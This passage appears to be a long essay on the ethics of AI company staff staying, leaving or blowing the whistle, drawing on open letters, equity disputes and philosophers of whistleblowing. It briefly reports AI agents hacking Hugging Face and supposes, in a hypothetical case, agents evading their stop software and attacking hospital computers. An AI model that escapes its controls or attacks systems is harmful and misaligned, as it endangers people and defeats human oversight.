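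For someone who thinks AI could kill everyone, *V* is so large that almost any chance of success outweighs any personal loss. But staying at the company to make its models safer could also have enormous value, so her pay hardly affects the comparison, and she has to work out which choice reduces the danger more.

### Could Kokotajlo have done more good with the money?

Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement in 2024, believing that refusing would cost him equity worth about $2 million. On LessWrong, a commenter asked whether his freedom to speak would do more good than the money, assuming he would have used it altruistically.

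At a salary of $394,500, the midpoint of METR's range for researchers, $2 million pays for about five researcher-years, ignoring tax and overheads. Pay was only about half of METR's spending in 2024, so the figure with overheads is probably nearer two and a half years. At an organisation paying $178,000, the same money would cover about eleven years of salary.

Suppose Kokotajlo expected to spend ten years on AI policy and forecasting, and that promising never to criticise OpenAI would have halved the value of his work. By signing, he would have lost the equivalent of five years' work. The donation would have funded the same amount of work before overheads, and half as much after them. If the promise would have reduced the value of his work by only 10%, he would have lost the equivalent of one year, and could have done more good by signing and donating the money. Both results assume that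 a year of his work is worth the same as a year of a METR researcher's.

Kokotajlo himself said he didn't know whether the sacrifice was worth it, and that he was a little scared of media attention.

One person who replied was much more confident, and would have been very surprised if refusing hadn't been worth it on altruistic grounds. He thought signing such an agreement should probably rule someone out of leading AI safety work, especially on policy, and that Kokotajlo had a decent chance of doing that work. Another commenter, who had signed several ordinary confidentiality agreements with OpenAI, strongly disagreed about those but thought non-disparagement agreements were much more of a problem.

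The commenter who raised the question added that rewarding people who refuse, as simeon_c suggested, might be worthwhile even if Kokotajlo's sacrifice wasn't. Others in his position may be less willing to give up most of their family's wealth, but may have equally important things to say.

Refusing was probably the better choice. Much of Kokotajlo's later work has been public forecasting and advocacy about companies like OpenAI, and readers would have had good reason to distrust it if he had secretly promised not to criticise one of them. His refusal also helped expose the agreement, and OpenAI then released most of its former staff from it, though he couldn't have counted on that. He ended up with both the money and his freedom to speak, so the outcome doesn't show which choice was better.

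### The case for staying

People inside a frontier company can study models that outsiders haven't seen, and they may be the first to notice a serious danger. Some employees say privately that they would speak up if they saw one. But companies share their most sensitive information with relatively few senior people, so a new recruit may never see it. An employee can also usually make only one dramatic disclosure, because the company will then keep her away from sensitive work. If she waits for evidence that would convince an outsider, she may speak too late.

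Staff also have some influence over what the company does. Safety research only helps if someone applies it to real models, which requires people inside the company who understand it. Those who favour joining argue that even raising the chance of a good outcome from 20% to 20.01% would be an extraordinary achievement for one person.

The classic reply to this argument is Thomson's (1968) *How Could Vietnam Happen?*, which looks back on his five years as an East Asia specialist at the State Department and the White House. He described an "effectiveness" trap, in which officials who doubted the war kept quiet about one decision to preserve their influence over later ones, and always had a reason to keep quiet because there was always a later decision.

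Speaking up inside didn't necessarily help either. George Ball, a senior diplomat, became the government's official devil's advocate on Vietnam. He felt he had fought for what was right and his colleagues felt they had given him a fair hearing, but the war kept escalating. President Johnson is said to have greeted another doubter as "Mr. Stop-the-Bombing". Thomson admitted he had enjoyed being called his boss's "favorite dove".

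The government also used its doubters to calm its critics. One of Thomson's colleagues, who had serious doubts, spent three-quarters of his working time on public relations about the war. A safety researcher at an AI company could be in a similar position if her main effect is to reassure customers and legislators that sensible people are in charge.

Thomson conceded that matters might have got worse faster if Ball had kept silent or left earlier, and he didn't claim that everyone should have resigned. His account is more useful as a warning about how people fool themselves than as evidence that leaving works. An employee can partly guard against fooling herself by writing down what she expects to change and by when, then asking a friend outside the company to hold her to it.

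Competition also limits an employee's influence. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares AI companies to players who would all be better off cooperating but each have a reason not to. An employee who persuades her company to slow down may simply help a less careful rival get ahead.

Some employees stay because they think a less careful person would replace them. This is plausible for safety researchers, since the company might hire someone who raises fewer concerns. The argument is weaker for an engineer who makes training faster, because her job may give her few chances to act on her caution, and she could be doing safety work somewhere else.

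### The case for leaving

Someone who gives up a lucrative job to warn about the company's work is easier to believe because she is acting against her financial interest. But a year after leaving, she may know little about the company's latest models, while a colleague who stayed can describe what is happening now. Hubinger's comments were striking partly because he still worked at Anthropic.

Leaving also lets people campaign, testify and publish without asking a manager. Their confidentiality agreements still apply, though, so they gain less freedom than they might expect. And an independent researcher may have no access to the model she is worried about.

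Many people leave because they don't want to contribute to something they think is dangerous. Opponents of working at frontier companies argue that even safety research often helps the companies build and sell more capable models. Their best example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Safety researchers did much of the work to develop it, and it made chatbots much easier to sell.

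On the other hand, one resignation barely slows a company with thousands of employees, and if a safety researcher leaves, the company may move just as fast but less carefully. This argument is less persuasive to people who object to taking part whatever the effect, as someone might refuse to work for a tobacco company even though they know it will easily hire someone else.

Much of the disagreement over whether to stay depends on whether frontier companies have any real chance of making very advanced AI safe. Someone who puts the chance at 20% will see safety jobs there as some of the most valuable in the world, while someone who puts it near zero will think the jobs mainly make a reckless project look responsible. On the first view, a safety researcher with good access and a specific plan can reasonably stay. On either view, engineers who only make the models more capable have a much weaker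 safety reason to stay.

### Does high pay affect people's judgement?

Safety researchers at frontier companies often earn far more than they could elsewhere, which gives them a financial reason to believe that staying does good. Even honest researchers may therefore examine the arguments for leaving a little more harshly than the arguments for staying.

Jay Bailey noticed this in himself while considering a job on a frontier company's safety team. As a precaution, he promised himself and several people close to him that he would donate everything he earned above what a lower-paying job would pay if he took it. He didn't think he needed the promise, because he already lived well below his means. But his interest in the job fell almost immediately, before he had an offer.

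Bailey concluded that people who think they are indifferent to money may still be influenced by it. He recommends the same commitment to anyone considering joining a frontier company to reduce the risk of human extinction. To make his own promise harder to break, he has given people permission to ask him about it, even in front of others, if he ever takes such a job.

Under this commitment, a researcher who chose a $1 million package over METR's $394,500 would have to give away the difference, $605,500 a year before tax. Bailey wouldn't recommend this for most careers because it removes the incentive to earn more, but he thinks removing that incentive is a good idea here.

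One person's account of his own feelings is weak evidence about anyone else's. Still, people can easily try the test by imagining that the company's job paid no more than the alternative and asking whether they would still want it.

The promise wouldn't remove every financial bias. A researcher who plans to donate her shares still has a reason to want the company to succeed, because her chosen charities would then get more money. Selling the shares as early as the company allows would help. The promise also wouldn't change the appeal of interesting work, prestige and talented colleagues.

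Critics of the companies have incentives too. People at safety non-profits get salaries, status and enjoyable research jobs from a field that exists because AI seems dangerous. They usually have less money at stake than people at the companies, so their bias is probably smaller. In both cases, the fact that someone benefits from a belief doesn't show that it's false.

### Savings, family, visas and seniority

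80,000 Hours has advised people to save enough to live on for at least six months, and ideally 12 to 18 months if they may want to make a major career change. The amount they need depends on who else relies on their salary. A single person who spends $6,000 a month could live on $120,000 for 20 months, but a family that spends $15,000 a month would run out in eight. American whistleblowers who had sued their employers were out of work for 1.1 years on average after losing their jobs. The single person could probably go that long without work, but the family would need a second income.

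People who work abroad may also lose their right to stay in the country if they are dismissed. In the United States, an H-1B worker generally has only 60 days after dismissal to find a new sponsor, change status or leave, however much she has saved. She may do better to let a colleague with permanent residence make the public statement, or to secure another job before she speaks, although the delay could be harmful if the danger is urgent.

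Senior employees can bear a loss more easily because they usually have more savings, better access to executives and a reputation that survives a dispute. But their loss is often larger because they are likely to own more company shares. Junior employees have less equity at stake but depend more on their manager's reference.

Organisations that support whistleblowers generally advise people to see a lawyer before they report anything, resign or sign an exit agreement. A lawyer can explain who an employee can report to with legal protection and which documents she may keep. The employee should get this advice before copying any files, and use her own phone and computer to find the lawyer, since the company can usually monitor its own devices. At $500 an hour, four hours of advice would cost Hannah $2,000, about 1% of what she would lose in six months without pay.

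### How acting together lowers the risk

Suppose a company is willing to fire five researchers over an open letter, but losing more would hurt it too much. If only five people sign, it can fire them all. If 500 sign and it picks five at random, each signer has a 1% chance of being fired. In practice, a company that wanted to punish someone would probably target the organisers, so they take a much bigger risk than the five-hundredth person to sign.

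A letter also shows people that their colleagues agree with them. Many employees might speak if they knew others would join them, but stay silent because nobody wants to go first. Staff at Google and OpenAI made this point in a letter urging limits on military AI, writing that attempts to divide the companies work only "if none of us know where the others stand", according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*.

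*A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* had only 13 signers in June 2024. That gave them little safety in numbers, so six relied on anonymity instead. Seven gave their names, but six of those had already left the company they were criticising or where they had formed their concerns. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee who signed by name. All four signers who still worked at OpenAI were anonymous.

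Anonymity protects people but makes them somewhat less credible, because readers can't tell how senior the signers are or what they have seen. It helps when well-known former employees sign too, because they can put their reputations behind the letter. The eminent AI scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell also endorsed it.

The group wanted four promises from AI companies:

1. Companies would not ban criticism about risks or punish it by withholding vested equity.
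2. Employees could raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. Companies would support open criticism, as long as staff protected trade secrets.
4. Companies would not retaliate against people who published confidential information about risks after other routes had failed.

The fourth promise would have been the hardest for a company to accept, because it meant tolerating some leaks. The Decoder reported that OpenAI already had an anonymous hotline and a new safety committee. But Sam Altman sat on that committee, so an employee with a complaint about him might not have been reassured.

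### The letter that the companies endorsed

Far more people signed the letter *Pacing the Frontier*. It appeared on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had hacked Hugging Face. A copy of the list of signers made that day has 1,134 entries, including anonymous ones (akrolsmir, 2026). By early August there were 1,324 (Willison, 2026).

The signers wanted the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They didn't ask any company to slow down immediately. Nolan (2026) explained in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that no company can credibly slow down on its own without risking its position, so the signers wanted neutral rules binding every company at once. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that many signers he had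 spoken to didn't want a pause.

Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter within about a day. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it, as did OpenAI's chief scientist and its chief research officer. Altman wasn't among the prominent signers, but he had recently said that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", Axios reported.

Andrew Trask's count, quoted by thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, found that the names on the list made up 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. These are rough estimates because Trask took the total number of employees from LinkedIn, but they suggest that Jasmine Wang's guess of 8–10% across the frontier companies was too high.

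The letter's mild wording probably helped it attract signatures. thezvi argues that the organisers struck a good balance between how much the letter said and how many important people would sign it. Someone who opposed a slowdown now could still agree that the world should be able to arrange one later. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thought the letter played down the danger. He objected that if experts disagreed this much about whether a bridge would collapse, someone would close it immediately, and its engineers wouldn't begin by praising the better commutes it could bring.

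### Does signing an endorsed letter test anyone's willingness to bear a cost?

A letter that the employer supports is a poor test of who would risk their job to speak out, because people who never would can sign it too. A hypothetical company might have 1,000 worried employees, of whom 100 would accept dismissal to speak out. If the employer supported a letter, all 100 might sign along with 600 of the others, so only 14% of signers would be willing to lose their jobs. If the employer threatened to fire signers, perhaps 60 of the 100 and 20 of the others would sign. The letter would have about a ninth as many names, but 75% of the signers would be willing to lose their jobs.

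Nobody could have told from the list of signatories who would later lose or give up a job. Coxon signed, and two months later he left Anthropic without his shares. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, signed the same text. So did Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Wang, whom OpenAI later dismissed, and Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief. There is no evidence that signing contributed to any of those departures.

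Signing carried some risk. Many people must have signed before they knew their employer would endorse the letter, and some may have worried about a future employer or a government hostile to AI regulation. In akrolsmir's copy, 267 of the 1,134 signers (24%) were anonymous, including dozens at Anthropic. They may have feared retaliation despite Amodei's signature, or wanted to avoid attention online. In 2024, by contrast, four of the five current employees who signed withheld their names.

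The list is also mildly encouraging for critics, since signing evidently didn't shut three of the signatories out of the industry. William Saunders and Daniel Ziegler, former OpenAI employees who signed the 2024 letter by name, were both working at Anthropic by July 2026, and Nanda was still at Google. But all three are skilled researchers, and Saunders and Ziegler, like Jan Leike, had mainly criticised one of Anthropic's competitors.

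The public comments are more informative than the signatures. Only 70 people left a comment, and most wrote about the industry in general, but a few went further. Swante Scholz, at Google, wrote "I worry my company is contributing to AI race dynamics" that make catastrophe more likely. Criticising your own employer by name takes more courage than asking the government for better tools, though it still falls well short of risking dismissal.

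A letter asking for something the employer had already refused would be a much better test of what employees are prepared to lose. For example, several hundred OpenAI employees could publicly demand that the company show its evidence against Balesni, Korbak and Wang or give them their jobs back.

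## Should people be expected to sacrifice their careers to speak up?

Someone who gives up a career to warn the public of a serious danger usually deserves admiration, but showing that they had a duty to do so is much harder. Under most ethical theories, a person has such a duty only if they have strong evidence and a good chance of being heard, or if they helped create the danger. Blaming someone for staying silent is even harder to justify, particularly for critics who have never taken a similar risk.

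Whether an act is admirable, whether it is a duty, and whether others may blame someone for declining are separate questions, though philosophers often answer them together. According to *Going Beyond the Call of Duty* (2000), a doctoral dissertation, the dominant view is that a person who exceeds their duty does so by choice, deserves praise, and would not have deserved blame for declining. People arguing about AI staff can move from "Coxon was brave" to "his colleagues should have left too" to "shame on those who stayed", but each step needs its own argument.

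### An engineer with something to report

Suppose Ben, a mid-level engineer at a frontier company, maintains the software that stops its AI agents when they do something dangerous. His tests show that the software sometimes fails when hundreds of agents work together. He thinks there is a 10% chance that agents will attack hospital computers within a year and kill about 200 people. Three colleagues who have seen the same results think the chance is closer to 1%. Fixing the software would delay a new product by two months.

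The company isn't breaking any law. Ben has told his manager, the head of safety and the board about the risk, and they all decided to accept it. He also told the state Attorney General, whose office had no rule to enforce. The only step left is to talk to a newspaper. He thinks there is a 5% chance that this would get the software fixed in time and a 50% chance that he would lose his job and a year's salary of $400,000. He has two children, a partner who works part-time, and enough savings for eight months.

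### De George's conditions

Richard De George, an American philosopher of business, proposed the best-known test, which Lee (2006), in *DeGeorge's Conditions*, quotes. An employee may go public about an unsafe product if:

1. the product will do serious and considerable harm;
2. he has told his superiors; and
3. he has exhausted the channels inside the company, including the board.

He has a duty to go public only if two more conditions hold:

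4. he has documents that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer that he is right and the company's policy is wrong; and
5. there is strong evidence that going public will prevent the harm.

Ben has clearly done enough inside the company. Whether he meets the first condition depends on the wording, because a 10% chance of an attack doesn't mean the product "will" do harm. De George's 1990 version, summarised in the teaching material *Exercise Resources (Hughes Obligatory)*, requires only a substantial threat of serious harm, which fits Ben's case better. Under that version, he is permitted to talk to the newspaper.

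He probably has no duty to speak up. His test results would convince an observer that the software fails, but not necessarily that the company is wrong to accept the risk, since three competent colleagues think the danger is small. He would also have to keep copies of the results, which could itself get him dismissed.

De George's condition about success changed over time in a way that matters a great deal to Ben. A 5% chance falls far short of strong evidence that publicity will work, and probably short of the "reasonable chance of success" in the 1990 version too. Ethics Sage's *When should you blow the whistle* gives another version, in which the chance of success must be worth the risk to the employee. A 5% chance of getting the software fixed might be worth the risk to a colleague who is single and has $5 million in the bank, so she could have a duty to speak up when Ben, knowing the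 same facts, is only permitted to.

The version that considers the employee's personal risk is the most sensible of the three. Bouville (2007) objects in *Whistle-blowing and morality* that De George's line between permitted and required whistleblowing ignores the employee, as if he were a device for delivering warnings. This criticism is fair for the early wording, but it doesn't apply once the employee's own risk counts.

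The rule about exhausting internal channels works for a car that will be on the road for years, but it works badly if a company plans to release an AI model on Friday and its board next meets in a month. An employee in that position could reasonably skip a step that can't produce an answer in time.

### Davis's objections and the duty not to take part

De George treats the whistleblower as a bystander who can prevent harm to strangers. Davis (1996) argues in *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing* that this doesn't fit what we know about actual whistleblowers. He says the mismatch is so common that the exceptions "seem to swamp the rule".

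He objects that a bystander normally has a duty to help only when helping requires little sacrifice, while whistleblowing often requires a great deal. On the standard theory, then, most whistleblowers did more than they had to, although many of them felt they were only doing their duty. He also objects that whistleblowers often reveal wrongs that have already happened or that threaten no physical harm, and that they often fail to prevent anything.

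His main example is Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the company that made the space shuttle's booster rockets. Boisjoly argued against launching Challenger the night before it broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. He then told a presidential commission what had happened. His testimony couldn't save the crew, but most people would call it whistleblowing, and many would say he had a duty to testify.

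Davis grounds the duty in complicity, meaning a person's own part in a wrong. On his theory, an employee must reveal what she knows to the public or its representatives when:

1. she learned it through her work for an organisation;
2. she belongs to the organisation voluntarily;
3. she believes that the organisation, though legitimate, is doing serious moral wrong;
4. she believes that her work will contribute to the wrong unless she reveals it;
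5. she has good grounds for both beliefs; and
6. both beliefs are true.

On this theory, a duty to speak doesn't depend on whether speaking would prevent the harm or whether the personal consequences are bearable. If Ben's company is doing serious wrong, he probably has a duty to speak because the company relies on the software he maintains. The theory would not give that duty to an engineer in billing who overheard the same facts, even if she had a much better chance of stopping the attack.

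So Ben has to decide whether the company is doing wrong or making a reasonable decision he dislikes. By his estimate, it is accepting a 10% chance that 200 strangers will die, or 20 deaths on average, to avoid a two-month delay. His colleagues' estimate works out to two deaths on average. Even two is a lot to accept for a product launch, so the complicity argument doesn't depend entirely on who is right about the odds. It also doesn't depend on whether the attack happens, just as driving drunk is wrong even if the driver gets home safely.

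Davis explains persuasively why people who build something dangerous have a special responsibility for it. Oxford University Press' *Whistleblowing* contrasts his focus on guilt with the view that preventing serious harm is what justifies whistleblowing. But Davis's theory is too harsh if it requires Ben to ruin his family for a disclosure that will almost certainly achieve nothing. It also lets Ben stop taking part with less sacrifice, by asking to move to another team or resigning quietly, though neither would undo the work he has already done. The harm-based view can also explain more than Davis allows. Boisjoly's testimony came too late for Challenger, but it could still have helped prevent the next accident.

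### Can heroism be a duty?

Philosophers call an act supererogatory when it is morally good but goes beyond duty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy dates the modern debate outside religion to J. O. Urmson's 1958 essay *Saints and Heroes*. Boot (2022) asks in *Whistleblowing, ethics of* whether the personal risks make whistleblowing supererogatory.

Urmson objected that moral theories usually sorted acts into duties, permissible acts and wrongs, which left no place for a soldier who throws himself on a live grenade to save his comrades. Nobody could have ordered him to do it or blamed the other soldiers for not doing it, yet calling his act merely permissible misses what is good about it. Even if he feels bound to do it, nobody else has the right to demand it of him.

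For Urmson, duties are the minimum people need from each other to live together. He thought that if a moral code were too hard for ordinary people to follow, they would lose respect for it and neglect its basic rules too. On this view, Ben owes his employer honest test results and owes the public a serious effort to fix the software. Going to the newspaper would be heroic, but it isn't his duty.

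Urmson also described a doctor who stays with his patients in a plague-ridden city. He is doing his duty, but he is heroic because fear would have made most people flee. A doctor from elsewhere who volunteers to go there has gone beyond duty. Ben is somewhere between the two. He is more like the doctor who stays, because his job is to stop dangerous agents, but that job doesn't include warning newspapers.

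In *'Saints and Heroes'*, her 1982 reply to Urmson, Pybus denies that any act goes beyond duty. She argues that if I sincerely call someone's courage morally good, I must think I ought to be that brave too; otherwise I'm just enjoying the spectacle. On her view, each person should use all the courage they have for whatever morality requires of them, which doesn't mean everyone should jump on grenades. For someone with agoraphobia, it might mean doing an elderly neighbour's shopping.

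Pybus has a point about insincere praise. A manager who admires whistleblowers in films and then ignores Ben's memo doesn't really value what he claims to admire. But people develop courage over a lifetime, and it doesn't follow that Ben must use all of his on this disclosure. He might need more courage to sit through a hostile board meeting, or to refuse to sign off the release. He could fully accept Pybus's argument and still decide that those are the things he morally ought to do.

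### Singer's demand for large sacrifices

Peter Singer argued that morality demands much more of us in *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972), written in response to mass suffering in East Bengal. His principle is that if we can prevent something very bad "without thereby sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance", we ought to do it. Anyone who walks past a child drowning in a shallow pond should pull the child out, even if it ruins their clothes. Singer saw no good reason to treat a child dying far away differently, so he concluded that most of what we call charity is a duty and that people in rich countries must give away far more than they do.

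If Ben were choosing between his career and 200 lives, Singer's principle would appear to require him to speak, since a career seems to matter less. On average, though, speaking would save 200 × 10% × 5% lives, or one, and cost him half of $400,000, or $200,000. GiveWell, which evaluates charities, has estimated that its top charities can save a life for very roughly $5,000. At that price, $200,000 would save 40 people.

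So under Singer's principle, Ben should keep quiet and donate if he would really give the $200,000 away. Speaking up would save as many lives as donating if the attack would kill 8,000 people instead of 200, or if it would kill 4,000 and Ben had twice the chance of success. If he keeps both his job and the money, he does neither of the things the principle might require. Singer's principle is therefore a weak argument for speaking up in particular, although it is a strong argument against doing nothing.

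Bouville uses a similar comparison to attack people who demand sacrifice from whistleblowers. He suggests that they could sell their houses and everything else they own and send the money to starving people, which would save more lives than any whistleblower could, without waiting for a scandal. Since hardly anyone does this, he calls it a lie to claim that people who can save lives must do so at great personal cost.

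That doesn't refute Singer, who knew that most people in rich countries violate his principle. A standard can be right even if people fail to meet it. Bouville's comparison is much better as a warning against selective blame. Someone who keeps their own income but tells Ben to give up his for strangers is holding him to a principle they don't apply to themselves.

### A duty that belongs to the organisation

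Ceva and Bocchiola argue in *Is Whistleblowing a Duty?* (2018) that whistleblowing can be praiseworthy but isn't a duty when it is an individual's act of dissent, and that it is a duty when it is part of how an organisation holds itself to account. In *Theories of whistleblowing* (2019), they contrast whistleblowing as an extraordinary act of conscience, taken as a last resort, with whistleblowing as an ordinary duty that lets an organisation correct itself. They think a full account needs both.

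Bocchiola and Ceva, in *Whistleblowing, or the resistance to institutional wrongdoing from within*, base the ordinary duty to speak up on the positions people hold. They write that officeholders share responsibility for examining and correcting their institution's failures. A hospital nurse who reports a dosing error needn't be a hero, because reporting errors is part of her job and the hospital should have a form for it.

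This theory applies clearly to Ben's memo to the board, which was part of his job, but less clearly to the newspaper. Ceva and Bocchiola developed their account with public institutions in mind, using cases such as Edward Snowden and Chelsea Manning. Public officials hold power on the public's behalf, while an engineer at a private company is accountable mainly to his employer. But frontier companies tell the public that they develop AI responsibly, and some have written that aim into their founding documents. Their staff plausibly share in that promise.

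Critics think Ceva's approach makes reporting too routine and spreads responsibility too evenly. *Whistleblowing and complicity in normative theorizing on political corruption* argues that whistleblowing should stay a last resort, and that people in a hierarchy differ in their power to resist wrongdoing. The head of safety at Ben's company could have stopped the release with one email. It would be strange to hold Ben equally responsible just because he also knew about the flaw.

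### Are AI staff under a stronger duty?

Ben's pay could strengthen his duty in two ways. A high salary lets people save, so losing a job does them less damage. It also means they profit from work that puts strangers at risk, as the owner of a polluting factory does. These arguments don't always apply to the same people. A researcher with $5 million in shares can afford to speak up whether or not she contributed to the danger. A new engineer still paying off student loans profits from the work but can't afford to lose his job.

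How much a person contributes to the danger makes a clearer difference. An engineer whose work makes a model more capable bears more responsibility for its dangers than someone who cleans the office, and Davis's theory explains why. It is harder to judge how responsible safety researchers are, because their work may reduce the danger, help the company sell its models, or both.

People who expect a catastrophe draw the strongest criticism. A comment on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Influence from within on AI doesn't work so bye bye* said the post was calling out people who put the chance of AI killing everyone in double digits "and take a salary from the AGI labs anyway". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most things people can.) These people can't use honest disagreement about the danger as an excuse. They could still sincerely believe that their work makes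 the catastrophe less likely, so the argument has to be about whether that belief is reasonable.

The extreme stakes of AI risk don't settle whether people should be expected to sacrifice their careers to speak up. If AI has a 10% chance of killing eight billion people, then even a one-in-a-million chance of preventing that would save 800 lives on average, which are worth more than any career. But speaking up could also backfire. A careless accusation could discredit later warnings or push out the only manager who cared about safety. If the chance of such a setback leading to catastrophe is also put at one in a million, the two effects cancel out. Nobody can estimate chances that small, so people could use this argument to justify almost any decision to speak up or stay silent.

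### Elmore against taking the job at all

Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, thinks that people who care about the danger shouldn't work for frontier companies. Elmore (2025), in *Selling out to AI companies is bad. Period. You will be corrupted*, tells those who do to "Wake up and quit." She accepts that placing safety-minded people in OpenAI made some sense when it was small. But she argues that the companies were in a race once ChatGPT had shown how valuable the product was, and that a company would then change one new employee among a thousand far more than the employee would change the company.

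Her more original argument is that people who work for the companies, hope to, or have friends there avoid saying how dangerous the work is. Some stay quiet because of agreements they have signed, and others because they defer to the people around them. She thinks the movement would do far more good by speaking plainly and building outside pressure.

One commenter asked what would happen if every employee from the effective altruism movement left. Elmore replied that almost nothing would change at the companies. That weakens her description of each of these employees as probably "a henchman for a supervillain megaproject", which implies that they help the companies. Another commenter suggested that both claims could be true, because these employees may fail to make the companies safer while still helping them build products that sell.

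Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher who replied to the post, called the advice overstated and probably harmful. In his experience, people at AI companies aren't inevitably corrupted, and working at one can give a person more expertise and a bigger audience. He thought the pressure to stay quiet was a bigger problem for people who want jobs in AI policy. If he's right, a duty to speak up would also fall on many people outside the companies.

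Elmore has also criticised individuals. In November 2025 Joe Carlsmith, a researcher who had worked at Coefficient Giving, announced that he was joining Anthropic, although he thought the technology such companies were building had a significant chance of destroying humanity's future. Elmore publicly responded, "Sellout". Mordechai Rorvig, who interviewed her for *The moral critic of the AI industry*, had felt until then that Carlsmith deserved some understanding, because his long explanation seemed anguished.

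In *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*, Shapira asked Elmore whether people should publicly shame those who join. He objected to her readiness to psychoanalyse them, and he was right to. People can check and argue about the claim that a job makes AI more dangerous, but telling someone they took it for the money is guessing at their motives, which gives them an easy reason to stop listening.

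In another reply to Elmore, Jason suggested that people who join could publicly state the "red lines" that would make them leave. These statements would provide a better basis for criticism. An employee who promised to resign if her company dropped a safety commitment, but stayed when it did, would have broken her own promise. Others could fairly ask her why without guessing at her motives or accepting Elmore's view of the whole industry.

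### Should people speak more bluntly?

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) asks people to sacrifice less than a career. In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, he urges people who fear that AI could kill everyone to say so "loudly and often", especially if they work in policy. He means courage in what people say, not an aggressive tone. He describes a dinner at which guests told an elected official about mild worries that AI could help Iran with nuclear material. The official replied that he worried about superintelligence wiping everyone out, perhaps starting within three years.

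Soares argues that soft language can also fail because it sounds suspicious. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, mostly asked companies for annual safety reports. Soares asks why its backers would propose paperwork if they really thought everyone might die. A friend who helped draft the bill thought instead that a slightly milder version might have passed. Soares concedes that the bill's failure fits both views.

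His best evidence is the response to a blunt book that he and Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote about the danger. Of seven national security professionals they approached, five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. But most elected officials and most people working in AI declined to comment, and cold emails to famous people got few replies. The results suggest that some influential people are more open to blunt warnings than advocates assume. They provide little evidence about what happens to employees who give such warnings, since hardly any of the people who praised the book risked their jobs by doing so.

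If Soares is right, speaking plainly harms people's careers less than they fear, which makes it easier to expect of them. He is most convincing about people who are already talking about AI risk. A policy adviser who tells a legislator that AI might cause "some disruption", while privately expecting extinction, is close to misleading her, and she may rely on what he says. Ben misleads nobody by not phoning a newspaper, so his silence needs much less justification than the adviser's understatement.

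### What limits the duty

Family is the most common reason for staying quiet. Bouville thinks people who don't want to lose a career present that wish as a duty to their children because a duty sounds better. That surely happens, but Ben's children do depend on him, and they had no say in his choice of employer. *Exercise Resources (Hughes Obligatory)*, written for students discussing an employee who reported faulty chip testing at Hughes Aircraft, lists her family among those she had responsibilities to, along with the public, her colleagues and her employer.

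How far having children excuses silence depends on what the children would lose. Suppose Ben's family can live decently on $120,000 a year, and he could be earning $180,000 at an ordinary software company within six months. His savings would support them until then, so his children's needs wouldn't justify silence about a serious danger. He might stay silent to keep his $400,000 salary, but that is his own interest, and Bouville is right that he should call it that. The excuse is much stronger if dismissal would force the family to leave the country or interrupt a sick child's treatment.

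Honest disagreement among colleagues limits the expectation to speak up in a different way. Suppose a danger isn't real, but each of 50 engineers who see the same test results has a 2% chance of wrongly concluding that it is serious enough to expose. The chance that at least one of them goes public is 64%. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. When anyone can act alone, the person with the most extreme estimate decides for everyone. Ben should therefore take his three colleagues seriously and try to find out why they disagree.

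An employee who thinks a risk is higher than his colleagues do shouldn't simply defer to them. Their estimates may be low because they also have salaries to protect, and if everyone waits for agreement, nobody will report a danger that only one person understands. An outside expert with no stake in the product would be a better check than the majority opinion among his colleagues.

Some secrets deserve protection. In *The Ethics of Government Whistleblowing*, Delmas (2015) treats leaks of state secrets as a kind of political vigilantism that is justified only when it is suitably constrained and reveals something the public ought to know. The same limits make sense for Ben. The public might need to know that the company's agents can escape its controls, but not the exact steps, which could help someone else attack a hospital. His promise of confidentiality also matters, but it can't oblige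 him to hide a serious danger from the people it would harm.

### Praise that costs the institution nothing

A company can praise courage in general and still leave its own employees unprotected when they speak up. A legislature can likewise invite whistleblowers to testify and then not pass a law to protect them. Praising whistleblowers is easy, and it can make their sacrifice seem like a normal part of speaking up when better rules would have made it unnecessary.

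Bouville criticises writers who treat whistleblowers as secular saints and seem to value the suffering that makes them saints. He also quotes the political scientist C. Fred Alford's observation that a whistleblower who suffers no retaliation is "just a responsible employee doing her job". Alford was describing how people see whistleblowers, but having employees who can speak up without retaliation, as an ordinary part of their job, would be a good goal for a company.

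Protecting people also changes what others can ask of them. If Ben were guaranteed a year's pay and an independent body could examine his evidence, he would lose little by reporting to it and would plainly have a duty to do so. Most of the dispute about heroism would disappear. It's hard to see why Ben should bear most of the burden when the companies and governments that could provide this protection have much more money than he does, and the public that would benefit from his warning is much larger than his family.

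For the same reason, critics who want more insiders to speak up should put some of their effort into supporting them financially. A campaigner who raises money for dismissed employees has more right to ask Ben to speak up than one who doesn't.

### Praise, duty and blame in Ben's case

Doing a duty can be heroic when fear would stop most people, as with Urmson's doctor, who stays with his patients during the plague. This counts against Bouville's argument that whistleblowing can't be both a duty and heroic because a hero does more than he has to. Calling Boisjoly's testimony a duty therefore doesn't make it less heroic.

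Small changes to Ben's situation give different answers:

| What Ben could do | Is it admirable? | Does he owe it? | May others blame him if he doesn't? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell his manager and the board about the test results | Somewhat | Yes | Yes |
| Refuse to tell customers that the software is reliable | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless refusing would ruin him |
| Tell a newspaper, given the facts as described | Yes | Probably not | No |
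| Tell a newspaper with a 60% chance of success and $5 million in savings | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tell a newspaper with a 60% chance of success and a sick child who depends on his job | Very | Arguably | No |

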